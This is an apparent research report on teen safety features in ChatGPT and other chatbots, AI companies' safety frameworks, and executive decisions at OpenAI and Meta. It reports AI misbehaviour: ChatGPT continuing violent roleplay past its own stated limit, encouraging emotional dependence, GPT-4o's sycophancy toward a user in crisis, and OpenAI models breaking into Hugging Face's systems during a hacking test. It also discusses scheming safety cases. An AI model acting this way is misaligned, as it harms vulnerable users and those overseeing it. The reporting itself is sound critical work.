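Parents with a linked account can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode. In this mode, ChatGPT guides a student through a problem with hints and questions instead of giving the answer. The feature adds "@study" to the start of each message. Testers found that a teenager can return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting the word once per chat, and ordinary ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. Teenagers can often get the answer without deleting the word. On the linked account of a 13-year-old with Study Hours on, 43% of responses came with a menu that included the option "Show me the answer".

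OpenAI says this is intentional. It told Fried that it had consulted education experts and teenagers and chose a flexible design over a hard parental lock. Its announcement accurately described Study Hours as times when Study mode is on by default, but a parent who sees a schedule in a menu called parental controls may well expect a lock.

The new homework reminders had even less effect. OpenAI said they would detect when a teenager was trying to take a shortcut and redirect them to Study mode. A reminder appeared in 91% of the tests with Study mode off, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of assignments before the launch. The reminder does little, at least for a student who has already decided to take the shortcut. Students who want to learn may benefit more. OpenAI says randomised trials of Study mode show better performance, but it declined to give The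 Next Web figures, according to the site's article *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

Quiet Hours, when a parent can block ChatGPT altogether, was harder to bypass, and testers managed it only by changing the device's time zone. Reminders to take a break appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts in three-hour sessions, spread over several chats, saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who spends an evening in many short chats would not get them.

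### Roleplay and friendship

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the test, before and after the teen mode launched. It also did not directly help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These are important successes, but parents already had much of this protection before the launch.

The rules on violent roleplay worked less well. OpenAI's published guidelines for users under 18 prohibit first-person violent roleplay even when it is not graphic, but in some tests ChatGPT announced a limit and then continued the scene. In another conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult.

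OpenAI had also promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship and other aspects of growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The answers before and after the launch were mostly the same in substance, and some had almost the same wording. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT usually suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk to the teenager, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

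The product still shows behaviour that the guidelines forbid. This gap between policy and practice is smaller than it may sound, because Common Sense Media also counts phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" as implying feelings. Many people would consider these ordinary politeness, and a chatbot that never used them might seem cold to a teenager in distress.

### Apps that telephone a parent

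Some products for teenagers do alert parents quickly. Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine tested five mental health apps. *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that when testers simulated a crisis in Sonar or Alongside, which schools provide to students, a staff member phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

In Sonar, students exchange messages with human coaches. The AI suggests replies and flags concerns, but a person sends every message and decides whether to call home. The contact details usually come from the school's records, so a call does not depend on a parent having linked an account. Students using Alongside talk to a chatbot. When it detects a risk, it asks the student a fixed series of questions and then alerts school staff.

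OpenAI might not be able to make similar calls. Sonar serves about 25,000 young people and Alongside about 100,000, while ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI often does not know who a user's parents are. It could still adopt part of the approach, for example by asking for an emergency contact at sign-up and having trained staff review the most serious cases.

Products that involve human staff still have weaknesses. Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor who relied on that label could have missed the disclosure. Sonar's coaches may start approving the AI's suggestions without much thought, the way many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands.

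An app designed for medical use isn't necessarily safe. Wysa, which has six million users and accepts children from the age of 13, let teenagers leave its suicide-crisis procedure after they denied once that they were in danger, and did not follow up. It also responded enthusiastically to signs of psychosis, and Common Sense Media rated it unacceptable.

### Other chatbots and AI toys

Tests of other general chatbots are older or less detailed. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI across 13 mental-health conditions. Testers used teen accounts for all but Claude, whose terms require users to be adults. They sent single messages and also held long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually.

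All four chatbots usually responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide, and better than their earlier versions had. They did much worse in long conversations. Gemini's teen version responded with admiration when a tester claimed to have special powers and to receive messages that nobody else did, which are possible signs of psychosis. Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder but stopped pursuing it when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered symptoms and at resisting attempts to change the subject, though it was the only one without a teen version. A teen mode therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will handle a vulnerable teenager better than a product meant for adults.

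This pattern fits Kasneci and Kasneci's warning about models that look safe when testers grade only single replies. All four companies have released newer models since November 2025, so these results may not describe their current products. The review did not cover parental alerts.

Character.AI is one of the best-known companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’* describes a 2025 assessment in which such products easily produced sexual misconduct and dangerous advice. Nina Vasan, who directs Stanford's Brainstorm lab, concluded that children should not use them until they have stronger safeguards. Her conclusion is about companion chatbots in general and does not show how well any particular protection in Character.AI works today.

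Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute also lists AI toys as an unacceptable risk. In 2026 Common Sense Media gave the same rating to Grok and the AI features in Google Search, and rated Claude a moderate risk. These products differ so much in purpose and age group that the ratings are a poor way to compare individual safety features.

### False confidence as a harm

Weak alerts can leave a family worse off than none, depending on how much less closely a parent watches. Suppose that a parent who watches closely would notice half of a teenager's crises. After switching on alerts, the parent relaxes a little and notices 40%. If the alerts independently catch 10% of crises, the parent now learns of

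0.4 + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.46, or 46%.

The family is slightly worse off than before, even though every alert it received was useful. With these invented figures, the alerts would have to catch more than about 17% of crises to make up for parents paying less attention. That threshold would be higher if the alerts mostly caught obvious crises that a parent would have noticed anyway, and zero if parents stayed as watchful as before.

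Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI's marketing may give parents this kind of false confidence. Fowler writes for the institute that ran the test. The argument is plausible, but the test measured only ChatGPT's behaviour. Researchers could survey parents about what they expect the alerts to catch, and run a trial to compare how closely parents supervise their children with and without the alerts.

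Some features may mislead people more than others. When ChatGPT says it knows that a user on an adult account is 13, a parent who reads the chat could easily assume that the teen mode is on. Teenagers can be misled too. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who find a chatbot good at homework may trust it just as much on mental health, and that those who feel supported by it may wait longer before telling an adult.

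OpenAI could reduce parents' false confidence without improving its classifiers. The app could show whether the teen mode is on and whether a new link is active yet. Common Sense Media also recommends that OpenAI publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take to arrive, and that each alert include the time of the conversation. Parents would then know which dangers they still have to watch for.

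## Do AI companies do what their published safety policies say?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can test a parental alert by opening an account and staging a crisis, but they cannot easily test the promises in a framework because most of the promised work happens inside the company. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what companies publish, which is good evidence of what a company has promised but weaker evidence of what it does.

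### What a framework commits a company to

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as significantly helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company must have safeguards, usually to prevent theft of the model and to limit what users can get it to do. A strict framework also requires the company to stop training the model, or to keep it off the market, until the safeguards are ready. Most frameworks describe how the company will make that decision.

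Some AI companies promised a safety framework but never published one, a gap between policy and practice that anyone can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists six companies that made this promise around an international summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not kept it, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI.

### Scoring the promises

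Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Median score | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, the search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
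| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept, and which thresholds follow from that | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, limits on misuse, and checks that these keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new. SaferAI, which scored the frameworks, also helped write the one from the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

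For models with "High" capability, OpenAI's framework describes "potential safeguards" against misuse in some detail but does not commit the company to any of them. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 50% on the criterion for precisely defined measures. OpenAI could use none of the listed safeguards and still keep to the wording of the list, so an outsider checking for a broken promise would not find one.

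Companies have a reason to write this way, since nobody knows which safeguards will work best on future models. A company could still commit to a result without specifying the method, for example that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer will succeed. No company scored above 10% for setting such measurable targets.

Some promises have also become weaker. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI described what it "would" do. In the August version, it mostly described what it "may" do and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

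Stelling and colleagues scored what each framework says without checking whether the company follows it, so a careless company with a long policy can score higher than a careful company with a short one. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could set a threshold so high that no dangerous model ever reached it and still receive credit for having a threshold.

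Vague commitments are part of a wider pattern in how AI companies write about safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed how the wording of 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic assigns duties and authority. The companies describe preventing harm as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who is accountable for harm that has already happened. Google, for example, advised governments to be cautious about changing AI liability law. The companies also present safety as a continuous process of testing and improvement. This describes the work fairly, but it makes failure hard to define because a company can always point to the next round of testing. Meyer and Rowan described a similar shift in focus from results to activities in schools and hospitals.

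De and colleagues are interpreting texts, and other readers might interpret the same sentences more kindly. Responsibility for a chatbot's effects may in fact be shared. The documents date from July 2025 or earlier, and readers cannot tell from their wording what the companies' staff do in practice.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known AI safety scorecard. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged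 the results.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The experts worked largely from policies, research papers, reports on models, press coverage and the companies' own survey answers. Some indicators, including several sets of safety benchmarks, measure how products behave. Others give companies credit for openness or political position, such as answering the survey or endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. All three companies with an F were among the four that did not answer the survey, which may partly explain their grades. Because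 the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views could easily affect whether an expert gives a company a C or a D. They are less likely to affect factual findings, such as whether a company has published a framework. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that let customers download their models and build their own controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not its failure to publish the framework it had promised.

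The two scorecards also show how much a score depends on the grading method. Anthropic's framework received 34% from Stelling and colleagues, and a later version received a B- from the Index, although both assessments used the same four headings. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's in one and lower in the other. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so the broad order is more reliable than any single score.

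The Future of Life Institute's most important finding in the Index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released, which the second version did not. Under such a rule, one company's lower standard can give the others a reason to lower theirs. The companies argue that a fixed threshold puts those that respect it at a disadvantage while less careful competitors carry on.

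In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither committed to doing so first. Their condition was that other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

### The White House commitments

Fifteen companies signed an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments to the American government in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

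Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

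A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. Some of the signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The White House created no way to check whether companies kept this promise, so the public cannot tell, and the 17% does not show that they left their models unguarded. A high score does not show that the commitments changed what a company did, because it may already have been testing its models before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done for each commitment, including whether they did anything differently because of it.

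### Test reports that are missing or hard to connect to decisions

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a system card, the report on safety tests that normally comes out with a model. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, but according to Stelling and colleagues it released its model Grok 4 without a system card. They add that Grok 4's performance on tests of hacking ability exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version.

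A late report is a smaller failure, but customers who adopt a model on its first day do so without it. Models that a company uses only internally raise the same problem because no public launch prompts a report. Anthropic now gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significant additional risks.

Even a detailed safety report may not show whether its results influenced a model's release. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they write that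 they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had intended it only as research.

The reviewers also found a problem in Google DeepMind's argument that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, since ordinary oversight stops anyone less skilled. They pointed to July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with one faulty update that nobody there was trying to hide. If an ordinary mistake can do so much damage, a model with access to important systems might not need exceptional stealth. The reviewers could raise this objection only because Google DeepMind had published its reasoning, and they praised the company for doing so.

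### Anthropic's revision of its policy

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic came close to promising to pause. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more capable models. However, Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, note that from the second version onwards a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

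The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

| If a model could... | Anthropic alone will... | Every developer should... |
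|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Compress two years of AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that even groups backed by major states could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |

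Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with similar models can show that they have contained the risk. Neither condition is met when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to release would be strongest.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since researchers at RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights to be "currently not possible".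 Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it argued that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund also attribute to the company the argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to examine its models too closely. If crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, staff have an incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

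The experts behind the Index were hostile to the change and recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Williams and Freund were more ambivalent. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny that a frank report will not. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the old pledge was firmer than it was. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep.

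Their argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about safety. A company can close the gap between its policy and its practice by weakening the policy, which makes nobody outside the company safer. However, Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and it explained the change in public, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. It also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It must also maintain a public list of safety goals and report whether it has met them.

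Outside checks on these duties are limited. A third party reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review could therefore detect a policy-practice gap but not a means-ends gap. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model capable of greatly accelerating research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic has gone beyond this requirement, and the evaluation group METR has reviewed some of its risk reports. Williams and Freund suggest other promises Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors do, such as a minimum level of investment in its safety goals.

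By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy, so anyone checking whether the company has kept its commitments first has to find out which version applies.

### When a framework changed what a company did

Frameworks have sometimes led companies to do costly work. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard before releasing models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block this kind of help, and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without proof that its models had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist and other companies have since introduced similar ones. Anthropic also describes the cost as reasonable, so the case does not show what it would have done if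 complying had meant falling far behind its competitors.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a harder test. Its framework includes a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, explains that a model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" at critical thresholds. On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the hacking threshold, and that it would pause any work on Astra that lacked stronger security controls.

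On 18 August OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the preliminary evidence about Astra and a security incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

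OpenAI used the delay to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which should alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The delay also came when investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth and its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

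The costs of the pause make it less likely that it was only for show, but they do not prove that the framework caused it. OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm's systems, and the company might have paused for that reason even without a written policy. OpenAI also did not halt all development, though it had only preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the threshold. Some commenters whom 刘 quotes suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and pointed out that outsiders could not check. OpenAI said it would publish a technical report on what it had learned. Outsiders could better judge the framework's role if OpenAI also published Astra's results against the threshold and its conditions for restarting the largest run.

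## How have executives' decisions changed the safety of AI products?

Safety policies leave many decisions to a company's managers, such as whether a tester's unease should delay a launch or whether to tell the police about a user. A few such decisions at OpenAI and Meta are now public because the company explained them, employees talked to reporters, or a lawsuit revealed internal messages.

These records deserve different amounts of trust. The people who write a company's post-mortem know a lot about what happened, and their admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but the writers choose what to leave out. Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying. Employees usually write internal messages before anyone knows how a decision will turn out, but they may only be repeating what a colleague heard, and the lawyers who quote the messages choose the passages. Anonymous employees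 can describe undocumented meetings, but readers cannot judge their motives. Plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with them at the expense of truth or their own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

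OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training went wrong. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

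Changing the weights in a model's reward can change which answers training favours. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 5.8. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

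OpenAI had several chances to notice the new version's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later described this as "the wrong call".

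*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. That return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

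In both accounts, good user numbers outweighed the testers' doubts, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, while the Times' sources say a team had identified the problem by name. Both statements could be true if the team raised the problem outside the formal review. Managers would be easier to excuse for overruling a vague impression than a specific warning about behaviour that their own rules discouraged. Neither account names the person who approved the launch, and the Georgetown brief listed this among its open questions.

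OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on the Monday. The post-mortem describes that version's answers as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the late-March update, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that Altman considered too sycophantic. The post-mortem does not mention this trade-off.

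OpenAI also had little idea how many users were in trouble. In March Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months.

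After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems in a model as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin but praised the longer one for its detail (Willison, 2025). The promises were harder to assess because, as Georgetown Law noted in July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

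The expert testers found a problem that the automated tests missed, but their work failed to protect users because managers gave their judgement less weight than the popularity figures. More testers would not have helped unless their objections could stop a launch.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta's written rules allowed chatbot behaviour that most parents would expect a safety feature to prevent. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation into an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. It permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but prohibited them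 from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and its spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Approval by several departments makes a simple mistake less likely, though senior people may not have read every example in such a long document. Contractors who followed the standards could have trained chatbots to do what Meta says it prohibits.

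A lawsuit then revealed some of the earlier arguments inside the company. New Mexico had sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the state won a dispute over including chatbot records, which Meta had called "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial. In January 2026 a court filing with internal messages became public. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries the full Reuters story about the filing, but its headline wrongly attributes the claim to the court. The original headline of Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) attributes it to the filing, which the state's lawyers wrote.

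| Date | What the messages describe | Whose words they are |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that portray minors, and its global head of safety agreed | Their own |
| February 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teens, and to stop adults using under-18 characters for romance | An unnamed employee's account of his view |
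| 20 February 2024 | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed", presented in terms of choice and non-censorship | A meeting summary |
| March 2024 | Staff had "pushed hard" for parents to be able to switch the chatbots off, but Meta's AI managers refused, citing "Mark's decision" | An employee's account of what the managers had said |

The messages are strong evidence that safety staff objected, because the objectors wrote them at the time. They are weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, since he wrote none of those cited in the filing. The employee who wrote down the claim about parental controls got it from the AI managers, who got it from Zuckerberg. It is still worth taking seriously, because employees discussing their work in 2024 had no obvious reason to invent it.

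Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents". Stone pointed out that even the selected messages show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not create under-18 characters for romance. He is right about those messages, but his quoted reply does not address parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected the controls.

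The meeting summary suggests Zuckerberg weighed protection against users' freedom to choose. His sworn testimony about Instagram in the same case is consistent with this. Asked why he had lifted a temporary ban on filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, he said he cared "a lot about not cracking down" on self-expression and had not found the examples of harm convincing, according to WTOP (2026). The reported messages do not show him weighing revenue. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, disagreed with the company's approach. He feared sexual interactions would become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

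After the Reuters investigation, Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing romance and self-harm with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025). In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready. These changes came roughly two years after the first objections recorded in the filing.

In August 2026 the judge in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in the state. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) says Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as intended. The judge considered misuse foreseeable, and noted that Meta had presented evidence of how often adolescents try to get round its safety tools. A court's findings are stronger evidence than one side's filing,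 but those on chatbots do not address Zuckerberg's role.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, including five pupils at her former school, and then killed herself.

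OpenAI said her activity had not met its threshold for a report, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Accounts differ on who applied this rule. Fortune (2026) describes a group of employees who debated whether to report her and decided not to, whereas The Decoder attributes the decision to management. British Columbia sued in September 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. As Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) explains, the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

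Other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendation to call the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, people responsible for the company's political relations made a decision that its safety reviewers should have made. Otherwise, managers may have applied a strict rule in good faith.

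There are serious reasons for such a rule. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, vent their anger and describe frightening thoughts that they would tell nobody else. If they expect the company to inform the police, some will stop, including people whom a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help. A visit from armed officers can also endanger someone in distress. OpenAI has users in many countries, and some governments would welcome reports of suspicious conversations. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a dilemma between public safety and protection from corporate and government surveillance.

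Even a careful system would report many innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a review process catches 90 of them and wrongly reports only one in 10,000 of the other users. The police would receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the reports would be correct.

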